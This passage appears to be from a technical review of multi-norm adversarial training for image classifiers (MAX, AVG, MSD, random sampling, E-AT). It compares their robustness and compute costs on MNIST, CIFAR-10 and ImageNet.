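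The ℓ2 specialist avoided gradient masking by luck. It scored 74.7% under ℓ2 PGD, while the masked ℓ∞ specialist scored 78.1% on the same test without ever having trained on ℓ2 changes. Learning the threshold filters would therefore have given the ℓ2 specialist a lower training loss, but its training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss and far better robustness to real attacks. Researchers had previously tended to think that training with a strong gradient attack protects against masking, and this case shows that it need not. Tramèr and Boneh suggest either training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending methods with provable guarantees to several attack types, which would give much weaker robustness.

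Maini and colleagues repeated the experiment at the same radii with a broader set of attacks and got even lower union accuracies, 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. They again found the threshold filters, and models with more of them did worse against gradient-free attacks. They criticised MAX and AVG for treating each attack in isolation and proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), an attack that chooses among the norms at every step.

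The filters depend on MNIST's black and white pixels, and CIFAR-10 shows no sign of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the Pointwise Attack left the MAX model with 83.4% accuracy and SLIDE left it with 63.1%, so following gradients worked much better. A conference reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper concluded from the smaller CIFAR-10 shortfall that some of the results might be artefacts of MNIST. That seems right for the three-norm result, but the five-point shortfalls on CIFAR-10 need another explanation.

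### Attacks that mix two types

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one attack type for each picture, but a real attacker could combine two. Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attack, in which the attacker divides a budget between two types. For some share β between 0 and 1, the attacker applies a change of the first type within β times its usual limit and a change of the second type within (1 − β) times its usual limit. With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker may rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and add ℓ∞ noise of up to half the usual radius.

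An attacker gains nothing by mixing attacks from two norms against a linear classifier. Such a classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the full attack of one type can lower that sum by 5 and the full attack of the other by 3, an even mixture lowers it by at most 4, so the attacker does better using only the stronger type.

A non-linear classifier has no such protection, as the toy model with the two votes shows. That classifier resisted attacks about 67% of the time when the attacker had to choose between an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 and an ℓ1 radius of 3. Suppose the attacker can instead combine two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius with one third of the ℓ1 radius. Moving each weak feature by 0.02 brings its mean to zero, and moving the strong feature by 1 brings it to zero too. The input then no longer depends on the label, so every classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

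An attacker can benefit from combining rotations and translations with noise, even against linear classifiers. The best place for the attacker to move the strong feature is often close by, so a small shift is enough and the rest of the budget can be used for noise.

Tramèr and Boneh tested their MAX models against affine attacks. For rotations with ℓ∞ noise, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image, and kept the worst result. For ℓ∞ with ℓ1, they updated the two perturbations in turn.

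| MAX model | Attacker picks one type | Attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The last row fits the linear case reasonably well. Tramèr and Boneh interpret the three-point drop as no real gain for the attacker, in line with earlier observations that networks behave almost linearly close to a data point. The drops for rotations are much larger, at 21 and 10 points. The affine attacker stays within the combined limits that the model trained on and still breaks many pictures that resist each attack separately. Training on every attack type in a list therefore does not cover their combinations, and adding the combinations to the list would further increase the computation needed for training.

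## 2020: Maini, Wong and Kolter combine several attacks into one

In MAX and AVG, each attack searches only its own ball. Maini and colleagues call these attacks myopic, because an attacker who may use any of the balls could move from one to another during the search. They also found that training on separate attacks tended to produce good robustness in some norms and poor robustness in others. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), replaces the separate attacks with one.

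### One iteration of MSD

The attack needs a radius and a step size for each norm. For a training picture x with label y, it works like this:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0.
2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value. All the norms share this gradient.
3. For each norm, add that norm's steepest step to δ, then move the result to the nearest point of that norm's ball. This gives one candidate change per norm.
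4. Run the network on the picture with each candidate change and keep the candidate with the highest loss as the new δ.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of iterations, then train the network on x + δ.

The steps and the ℓ∞ projection are the same as in ordinary PGD. The ℓ2 projection scales down the whole change proportionally. The ℓ1 projection reduces the size of every pixel's change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total fits within the limit.

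For example, a picture has three pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70. The radii are 0.10 for ℓ∞, 0.15 for ℓ2 and 0.20 for ℓ1, and the step sizes are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14. After the first iteration, δ is (0.06, 0.06, −0.06) and the loss is 0.90. The gradient there is (8, 1, −4), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.08.

| Norm | Step | δ plus step | After projection | Loss |
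|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | +0.06, +0.06, −0.06 | 0.12, 0.12, −0.12 | 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 | 1.42 |
| ℓ2 | +0.08, +0.01, −0.04 | 0.14, 0.07, −0.10 | 0.113, 0.057, −0.081 | 1.40 |
| ℓ1 | +0.14, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.06, −0.06 | 0.16, 0.02, −0.02 | 1.50 |

The last column assumes that the loss follows the gradient exactly. MSD keeps the ℓ1 candidate, and the picture becomes (0.66, 0.42, 0.68). An ℓ∞ attack could not have produced this picture, because the first pixel has moved by 0.16, more than the ℓ∞ limit allows. The next iteration starts from this picture and again compares candidates from all three norms.

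Every iteration ends with a projection, so the final change always lies inside one of the three balls. MSD searches the same set as MAX and does not mix two budgets as Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack does. It can beat MAX only by finding a point in that set with higher loss. If the loss were linear, as in the example, MSD would gain nothing, because a separate ℓ1 attack would already reach (0.20, 0, 0), the point with the highest loss in the three balls.

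On a real network the loss surface is curved, so a step in one norm may lead toward an adversarial example that the other attacks would have missed. But MSD always takes the best single step, which can lead it away from a norm ball where a longer search would have done better. MSD is therefore not guaranteed to beat MAX on a given image, and Maini and colleagues describe it only as "potentially stronger".

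In practice, the ℓ1 step changes several values at once, as in SLIDE. Maini and colleagues drew the number of values at random between 5 and 20, and found that the randomness reduced gradient masking.

### Fewer backward passes

In each iteration, MSD needs one forward pass for each norm's candidate and a single backward pass. The winning candidate's forward pass can be reused to compute the next gradient. MAX needs a forward and a backward pass for each norm. With three norms, MSD makes four passes per iteration and MAX makes six, compared with two for a single-norm attack. If forward and backward passes take equally long, MSD takes twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training and MAX three times as much. Croce and Hein (2021) give about the same factors in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. As the number of norms grows,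 MSD's computation approaches half of MAX's.

The actual saving also depends on how many iterations each attack runs. The table uses the settings that Maini and colleagues list, and counts forward and backward passes separately.

| Attack passes per training picture | Iterations | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: MAX or AVG | 40 + 50 + 50 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10: MSD | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
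| MNIST: MAX | 50 + 100 + 100 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| MNIST: AVG | 50 + 100 + 50 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| MNIST: MSD | 100 | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Training the three CIFAR-10 specialists also takes 280 passes in total, so MSD trains one model with about 30% fewer passes. On MNIST, MSD does not clearly reduce the number of passes, because it runs as many iterations as the longest single attack. The MNIST rows leave out restarts of the ℓ1 attack. Including them would raise the totals for MAX and AVG.

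Maini and colleagues write that their methods have "the same computational complexity as standard adversarial training". This is true only if constant factors are ignored, and they matter to a defender with a fixed budget. The experiments were still small enough to run on modest hardware, such as a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

According to *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), cutting MSD to five steps reduces its training time further, to about that of ordinary PGD training, but its union accuracy also falls to about that of PGD training.

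Dropping the ℓ2 candidate looks more promising. Croce and Hein found that MSD usually chose the ℓ∞ step during training on CIFAR-10. It chose the ℓ1 step a quarter to a third as often, and the ℓ2 step almost never. Maini and colleagues had left ℓ2 out on MNIST, which lowered accuracy under PGD by one point for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 and by two for ℓ2.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Maini and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network and the same radii as Tramèr and Boneh. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, and the usual radii, except that the ℓ∞ radius was 0.03 instead of 8/255. They tested each model on 1,000 images with about fifteen attacks, some of which use no gradients, and ran nearly every attack from ten random starting points.

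| MNIST, accuracy in % | ℓ∞ specialist | ℓ2 specialist | ℓ1 specialist | MAX | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 | 62.7 |
| ℓ2 | 13.6 | 69.2 | 38.5 | 61.9 | 60.1 | 67.9 |
| ℓ1 | 4.2 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| Union | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 34.9 | 58.4 |

| CIFAR-10, accuracy in % | ℓ∞ specialist | ℓ2 specialist | ℓ1 specialist | MAX | AVG | MSD |
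|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.3 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 81.0 | 84.6 | 81.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 50.7 | 28.3 | 0.2 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| ℓ2 | 57.3 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| ℓ1 | 16.0 | 46.6 | 7.9 | 39.4 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Union | 15.6 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 47.0 |

MSD has the highest union accuracy on both datasets, by 16.3 points on MNIST and 6.4 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its accuracy varies by about five points across the three norms, compared with 26 for AVG.

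On CIFAR-10, AVG is slightly more accurate than MSD against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Its union accuracy is lower because it is 5.5 points less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks, to which both models are most vulnerable. MSD's union accuracy is one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly every image that resists the ℓ∞ attacks also resists the others.

MAX beats AVG by 7.2 points on MNIST but trails it by 5.7 on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues take this reversal as further evidence that both methods are unreliable. It could also mean that one of the CIFAR-10 models trained badly, since Tramèr and Boneh's MAX model was slightly ahead of their AVG model on that dataset.

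### How much MAX and AVG depend on tuning

To compare the methods fairly on MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained models with 24 combinations of step sizes for the three norms. They tested the models against PGD in all three norms and the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. MAX passed 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the runs (two or three of 24), and AVG was even more sensitive to the step sizes. MSD passed 50% in about 40% of the runs (about ten of 24).

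Nearly all the models exceeded 50% accuracy when Maini and colleagues used only the gradient attacks, and the Pointwise Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy. The runs therefore differed mainly in how badly the model masked its gradients. The final AVG model had 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack, while MSD had 70.4% and 70.7%.

Step sizes are a useful control in MSD because it chooses one norm's step at every iteration, and increasing a norm's step size can make its step be chosen more often. Changing the ℓ∞ step size affected how many threshold filters the MSD models learned, but made almost no difference to the filters of MAX and AVG models, whose attacks run separately.

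The MAX and AVG models in the tables therefore needed more intrusive adjustments:

- On MNIST, both trained with an ℓ1 radius of 12 instead of 10. MAX also needed a stronger ℓ1 attack, and Maini and colleagues stopped its training after the fourth of 15 epochs, before it could drift towards ℓ∞ robustness alone.
- On CIFAR-10, both trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, although the test used 0.5.

A defender could make the same adjustments, but finding them takes extra training runs, and the compute for a single run doesn't include those. If only one MAX run in ten gives an acceptable model, the search takes far more compute than the extra backward passes. However, this evidence comes from MNIST, where black and white pixels make gradient masking more likely. Maini and colleagues did not report a similar search on CIFAR-10.

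### Comparison with Tramèr and Boneh's own models

On MNIST, Maini and colleagues' results for MAX and AVG are 10 and 15 points lower than those Tramèr and Boneh reported at the same radii. Part of the gap comes from Maini and colleagues' broader evaluation. Their MSD model scored 58.4% on it, and 65.2% when they tried to reproduce Tramèr and Boneh's narrower one.

| Union accuracy in %, attacks modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's | AVG | MAX | MSD |
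|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 63.2 |

The AVG and MAX columns are Tramèr and Boneh's published results. For the CIFAR-10 row, Maini and colleagues trained a new MSD model with the same wide network and the same smaller radii.

Maini, Wong and Kolter give two reasons why their main results are lower. They used more attacks, including DDN, an ℓ2 attack that was strong against most of the models. They also restarted their attacks ten times, which they estimate lowers accuracy by five to ten points. They left restarts out of this comparison because they believed Tramèr and Boneh had not used them.

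But Tramèr and Boneh had run their gradient attacks from 20 or 40 random starts, so the comparison favours MSD. MSD probably still leads on MNIST, because even the stricter 58.4% is above 52.4%. On CIFAR-10 it leads MAX by only 2.1 points, and restarts alone could remove more than that.

### Stronger tests of the released models

Maini and colleagues note in slides about the work that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) reproduced its results on both datasets. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz and colleagues compared their own defence with training on several attack types, using seven attacks per norm with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations.

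Croce and Hein later introduced an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack in *Mind the Box*. It reduced the ℓ1 accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 MSD model from 53.0% to 46.5%, and that of the AVG model from 54.0% to 46.8%. They then retested union accuracy in their fine-tuning paper.

| Released model | Union accuracy reported | Union accuracy retested |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MSD | 58.4% | 48.7% |
| MNIST, MAX | 42.1% | 20.3% |
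| MNIST, AVG | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 47.0% | 41.4% |

The CIFAR-10 retest used a larger ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, which accounts for a little of that drop. On MNIST, MSD fell by almost ten points, but its lead grew because MAX lost more than half of its union accuracy.

Croce and Hein also retrained every method on CIFAR-10 with 10-step attacks and averaged three runs for each. These results reflect the methods better than a test of single released models does.

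| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy in % | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

MAX and MSD reach the same accuracy here, and nearly the same on a larger network (47.4% and 46.9%). The 12-point lead for MSD that Maini and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to reflect a poorly trained MAX model. Croce and Hein's runs differed from theirs in several ways, including the learning-rate schedule, the number of attack steps and the ℓ1 attack, so it isn't clear which change improved MAX's result. On CIFAR-10, MSD's remaining advantage is that it needs only about two thirds of the computation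 to reach the same accuracy.

### When a model trained on several attacks beats a specialist

In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, MSD, like AVG, outperforms the ℓ1 specialist against ℓ1 attacks and the ℓ2 specialist against ℓ2 attacks. MSD keeps 53.0% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks and 64.3% against ℓ2 attacks.

The ℓ1 result is mostly due to the specialist's failed training. That specialist scored 69.1% under the kind of ℓ1 PGD it had trained on, but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. Training on all three norms seems to have protected MSD from this failure. Croce and Hein's better-trained ℓ1 specialist scored 59.5%, ahead of their MSD model at 49.5%.

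The ℓ2 lead, which was only 2.7 points on 1,000 images, also disappears in Croce and Hein's runs, where the ℓ2 specialist is ahead by 2.8 points.

The effect is smaller but still present in models that continue from a specialist. Croce and Hein trained an ℓ2 specialist, which had 68.6% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, for three more epochs on all three norms. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose to 70.2% with AVG, 69.4% with MAX and 69.2% with MSD, averaged over five runs each. Union accuracy rose much more, from 23.1% to between 36.8% and 40.0%. They also trained an ℓ1 specialist for three epochs on ℓ2 attacks alone. It reached 69.8% ℓ2 accuracy, about a point more than an ℓ2 specialist trained from scratch.

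Croce and Hein did not report an ℓ2 specialist with three more epochs of ℓ2 training, so these gains may come partly from the extra epochs. There is also reason to expect a real benefit, in ℓ2 more than in the other norms, because training against ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks already provides much of the robustness needed against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 specialists keep 59.7% and 64.9% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, but only 6.3% and 22.1% against each other's attacks.

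The effect does not always occur, even for ℓ2. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned a much larger ℓ2 specialist on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. When the specialists are well trained, the known exceptions exceed the supposed upper limit by a percentage point or two.

On MNIST, MSD trails each specialist on that specialist's own attack type, by no more than 1.3 points in ℓ2 and 5 points in ℓ1, but by almost 28 points in ℓ∞. A defender who expects only ℓ∞ attacks on digits would be much better off with the ℓ∞ specialist than with a model trained on all three norms.

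### Why MSD does not extend directly to warps and colour shifts

MSD stores its progress as a single δ, a list of amounts to add to the pixel values. Steps for all three norms can update this list, so the result of an ℓ∞ step is a valid starting point for an ℓ1 step. A short calculation finds the nearest point in each norm's ball.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, describe a spatial attack that rotates the image and a colour attack that shifts its hue. Each has only one variable, the rotation angle or the shift around the colour wheel. At each iteration, the attack computes how the loss changes with that variable, moves the variable by a fixed step and clips it to an allowed interval.

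Suppose MSD has just taken an ℓ∞ step and must now compute a rotation candidate. The image contains pixel noise that no rotation of the original would produce, so there is no current angle to step from. The projection would have to search for the angle at which the rotated original is closest to the noisy image. Because the noise is small, that angle would often be near zero, and the attack would lose its progress. StAdv and ReColor have the same problem with more variables, since StAdv uses a displacement for every pixel and ReColor uses a function over colours.

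A defender could instead keep a separate angle, warp and pixel change for each picture, update all of them and compare the losses. Each attack would then have its own altered picture and need its own backward pass, so the method would lose MSD's saving in computation and amount to MAX.

Hsiung and colleagues apply their attacks one after another to the same picture. Each attack transforms the output of the one before, so the order matters, and they optimise it too. This raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet compared with a random order. Their attacker may use every attack at full strength on one picture, whereas under union accuracy the attacker chooses only one. Training against this attacker is a harder problem than the one MSD addresses.

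MAX and AVG avoid these difficulties because they need only the final image from each attack and the loss on that image. They can include StAdv or ReColor without changing the method, but the defender has to run every attack in full.

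## 2020 to 2026: making training on several attack types cheaper

MAX, AVG and MSD run every attack type on every training image, so each added type makes training slower. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, avoided this slowdown by running only one randomly chosen attack type on each batch.

### One random attack per batch

Random sampling needs as much computation as the average specialist, while AVG needs as much as all the specialists combined. For example, with two 10-step attacks and one 20-step attack, the specialists need 11, 11 and 21 passes per training picture, so AVG needs 43 and random sampling needs about 14 on average. Random sampling's average stays about the same however many similar attacks the defender adds.

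If random sampling picks each attack type with equal probability, the expected loss on a batch equals the AVG loss. Random sampling therefore minimises the same objective as AVG, with noisier updates, and should reach similar accuracy.

Madaan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, a network of about 36 million weights. The attack radii were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and about 7.8 for ℓ1. Each accuracy is the mean of three runs. The last row is their full method, which adds learned noise to random sampling.

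| CIFAR-10, accuracy in % | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 86.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 41.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 89.4 | 28.8 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 49.6 | 28.6 | 3.7 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| AVG | 86.0 | 34.1 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 34.1 | 16.9 |
| MAX | 84.2 | 39.9 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 54.1 | 39.7 | 16.3 |
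| MSD | 82.7 | 43.5 | 63.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
| Random sampling | 86.6 | 35.1 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| Learned noise | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 57.2 | 41.4 | 8.4 |

Training time closely matched the number of passes. The three specialists took 16.3 hours in total, about as long as AVG or MAX, and averaged 5.4 hours each, about as long as random sampling. Random sampling matched AVG's accuracy in a third of the time, but its union accuracy was almost eight points below MSD's.

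MSD is the exception, since it should need fewer passes than MAX but took slightly longer here. In later timings by Croce and Hein, MSD was faster than MAX, as expected.

The accuracies in the ℓ1 column are probably too high. The ℓ1 specialist resists 80.7% of ℓ1 attacks but no ℓ2 attacks, which suggests gradient masking, because Croce and Hein's ℓ1 specialist with the same architecture keeps 65.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Madaan and colleagues tested ℓ1 robustness with SLIDE, EAD and salt-and-pepper noise, before an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack existed. Their union accuracies should be less inflated, because nearly all the failures of the combined models come from ℓ∞ attacks.

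### Learned noise

The learned-noise method adds a second network, the generator, which takes a clean picture and random numbers and produces noise for that picture. For each batch, training goes like this:

1. Draw one attack type at random and attack the pictures.
2. Add the generator's noise to the clean pictures, and project the result onto the ball of the attack type drawn.
3. Make a temporary copy of the classifier and update it on the noisy pictures.
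4. Measure the copy's loss on the attacked pictures, and adjust the generator to lower that loss.
5. Produce new noisy pictures with the adjusted generator.
6. Update the real classifier on the attacked pictures, with a penalty if its predictions differ between the clean, attacked and noisy versions of a picture.

The generator thus learns to produce noise that makes training on it useful against the attacks. The noise need not resemble any attack.

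Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the penalty in the last step. When Madaan and colleagues used the penalty with plain random noise, union accuracy rose from 35.0% to 40.6% and training took 6.8 hours. Learning the noise added only 0.8 points and took another 1.6 hours. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the penalty added 4.9 points and learning the noise added 3.1.

Training with learned noise takes half as long as the older methods and gives the best average accuracy on all three datasets tested, but its union accuracy is less impressive.

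| Union accuracy in % (training hours) | AVG | MAX | MSD | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.1 (16.9) | 39.7 (16.3) | 42.7 (16.7) | 41.4 (8.4) |
| SVHN | 20.4 (24.1) | 28.8 (22.7) | 34.1 (23.7) | 34.2 (11.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.6 (26.8) | 29.8 (24.4) | 29.4 (25.2) | 28.1 (13.2) |

In a retest by Croce and Hein at the usual ℓ1 radius of 12, the learned-noise method reached 43.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took 1,500 seconds per epoch, while plain random sampling reached 45.7% and took 925 seconds. Croce and Hein ran the original code for learned noise but gave random sampling a stronger training attack, so the result doesn't show that learned noise is harmful. It suggests that a better training attack can improve accuracy more than the noise generator does.

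Random sampling works with any attack that produces an image, including those outside the ℓp family. When Madaan and colleagues added a spatial attack to the three ℓp attacks, accuracy against spatial attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.4% to 68.9%. Training time fell from 8.4 to 6.0 hours, presumably because the spatial attack is faster than the others and lowers the average time per attack.

### Leaving out ℓ2

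Croce and Hein reduced the computation further by leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch and relies on the geometric relationship between the norms for ℓ2 robustness.

A model that resists every change in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls also resists any ℓ2 change small enough to lie inside one of them. To get outside both balls with the smallest possible ℓ2 change, an attacker moves one value by the full ℓ∞ limit and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other d − 1 values. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is therefore

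√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

For CIFAR-10, with ε₁ = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this comes to 0.22, less than half the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

A linear classifier has a much larger guarantee, because mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes gains an attacker nothing against it. Resisting both balls then means resisting every mixture of them too, a larger region called the convex hull. The largest ℓ2 ball inside it has radius

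ε₁ / √( r − α + α² ), where r = ε₁/ε∞ and α is the fractional part of r

For CIFAR-10, r is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. Croce and Hein print 0.6178, which looks like an arithmetic error. Since 0.614 is larger than the ℓ2 attack radius of 0.5, a linear classifier trained successfully on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ would need no ℓ2 training.

A linear classifier that adds up m pixel values and ignores the rest shows where this number comes from. The ℓ1 attacker can shift the sum by up to 12, and the ℓ∞ attacker by up to 0.0314 × m. To resist both, the classifier needs a margin as large as the bigger shift. An ℓ2 attacker with radius ε₂ can shift the sum by up to ε₂ × √m.

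| Values added up (m) | ℓ1 shift | ℓ∞ shift | Margin needed | ℓ2 radius that overcomes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 3.1 | 12 | 1.20 |
| 382 | 12 | 12.0 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.99 |

The ℓ2 attacker does best when the other two attackers are equally strong, and even then needs a radius of 0.61.

Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein checked whether the rule still holds. They trained models with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 for ℓ∞ and 6 for ℓ1 to 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 24 for ℓ1. The models' measured ℓ2 robustness was similar for every pair, and the convex hull predicts nearly equal values. The first formula predicts an ℓ2 radius that rises from about 0.13 to over 0.4 across the pairs. In MAX training, too, the ℓ2 attack almost never gave the highest loss of the three attacks.

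The shortcut stops working when the ℓ2 radius is larger than the convex hull covers. On MNIST, the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii give an ℓ2 radius of about 1.7, but the test uses 2. At that radius, E-AT kept 56.4% accuracy against ℓ2, compared with 65.7% for random sampling over all three norms. The effect was stronger when *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 radius to 1.5. E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX.

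### Choosing which attack to run

When training a new network, E-AT can choose between its two attacks with equal probability. An existing specialist already resists one of them, so Croce and Hein draw the weaker side more often. The probability of running attack p, which is either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, is

error_p / (error₁ + error∞)

Each error is a running average, reset at the start of each epoch, of the share of attacked training pictures that the model misclassifies. The average uses batches the model is already training on, so the rule needs no extra attacks.

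For example, a model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks misclassifies 52% of pictures under ℓ∞ attacks and 92% under ℓ1 attacks. The chance that a batch uses ℓ1 attacks is then 92/(52 + 92), or 64%. If fine-tuning changes the error rates to 56% under ℓ∞ attacks and 51% under ℓ1 attacks, that chance falls to 48%.

On CIFAR-10, the rule improves union accuracy only slightly over equal probabilities. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned specialist models, it added nothing for the ℓ∞ specialist, 0.5 points for the ℓ2 and 0.7 for the ℓ1. The largest CIFAR-10 gain was 1.3 points, for a WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch. On MNIST the gain was 4.7 points, though results varied by about four points from run to run.

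How attack types are chosen during training may matter more when there are many of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tune on 21 types, including blur, fog and colour changes. MAX or AVG would need 21 attacks for every picture. Uniform random sampling needs only one, but it may draw the same type several times in a row and make the model less resistant to the others.

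Their method scores each attack type on three things:

- how quickly the model's loss on that attack has been falling;
- whether losses on other attacks fell or rose while the model trained on it;
- how rarely the method has drawn it, which adds a bonus of √(2 ln N / N_v), where N is the total number of draws and N_v the number for that type.

The chance of drawing an attack type is proportional to its score. Suppose that after 420 draws, one type has been drawn 60 times and another 20 times, and that training on either has had no measurable effect. Their scores are 1.45 and 1.78, so the second is about 23% more likely than the first to be drawn next.

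Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an ℓ∞ specialist on individual attack types for three epochs each. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the other types, but training on most of the others lowered ℓp robustness. A defender who faces both ℓp and other attacks therefore can't assume that training on any one type will protect against the rest.

### Turning a specialist into a model for all three norms

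Croce and Hein save the most computation by starting with a model already trained to resist one attack type. They trained it further with E-AT for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one epoch on ImageNet, where training is far slower.

| Specialist | Accuracy on its own attack, before → after | Union accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 48.1% → 44.3% | 7.7% → 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 50.9% → 46.0% | 5.0% → 43.4% |
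| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20, ℓ∞ | 56.6% → 49.3% | 8.5% → 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞, extra data | 65.6% → 54.3% | 8.1% → 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ1 | 60.3% → 55.7% | 22.0% → 40.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 29.8% → 27.3% | 0.0% → 21.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, ℓ∞ | 41.7% → 36.4% | 2.7% → 26.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 40.5% → 41.0% | 13.5% → 23.1% |

The ImageNet radii are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1, and XCiT-S is a small vision transformer.

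With the ResNet-18, three epochs took about eight minutes on one V100 graphics card, compared with about 3.6 hours for 80 epochs of E-AT from scratch. The union accuracies were almost the same, at 42.2% and 42.4%. The comparison leaves out the time spent training the specialist, which is fair only if the defender already has a specialist model.

Training a model on more attack types lowers its accuracy on the original attack. On CIFAR-10, models first trained on ℓ∞ attacks lose between 4 and 11 points of accuracy on those attacks, and the strongest model loses the most. A defender who mainly expects ℓ∞ attacks may not want to accept that loss.

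A model fine-tuned only on the new attack loses much more of its original robustness. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the WideResNet-70-16 on ℓ1 alone, its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Dai and colleagues later studied this forgetting over sequences of attacks that also include StAdv and ReColor.

Longer fine-tuning helps somewhat. In a single run, the ResNet-18's union accuracy rose from 41.2% after three epochs to 43.1% after five, but only to 43.2% after 15. The ResNet-50 reached 42.8% after only one epoch.

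The starting model has to be robust to at least one attack type, though. A non-robust ResNet-18 reached only 29.8% union accuracy after three epochs of E-AT, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. After 15 epochs, union accuracy had risen to 40.0%, but clean accuracy was still only 76.0%.

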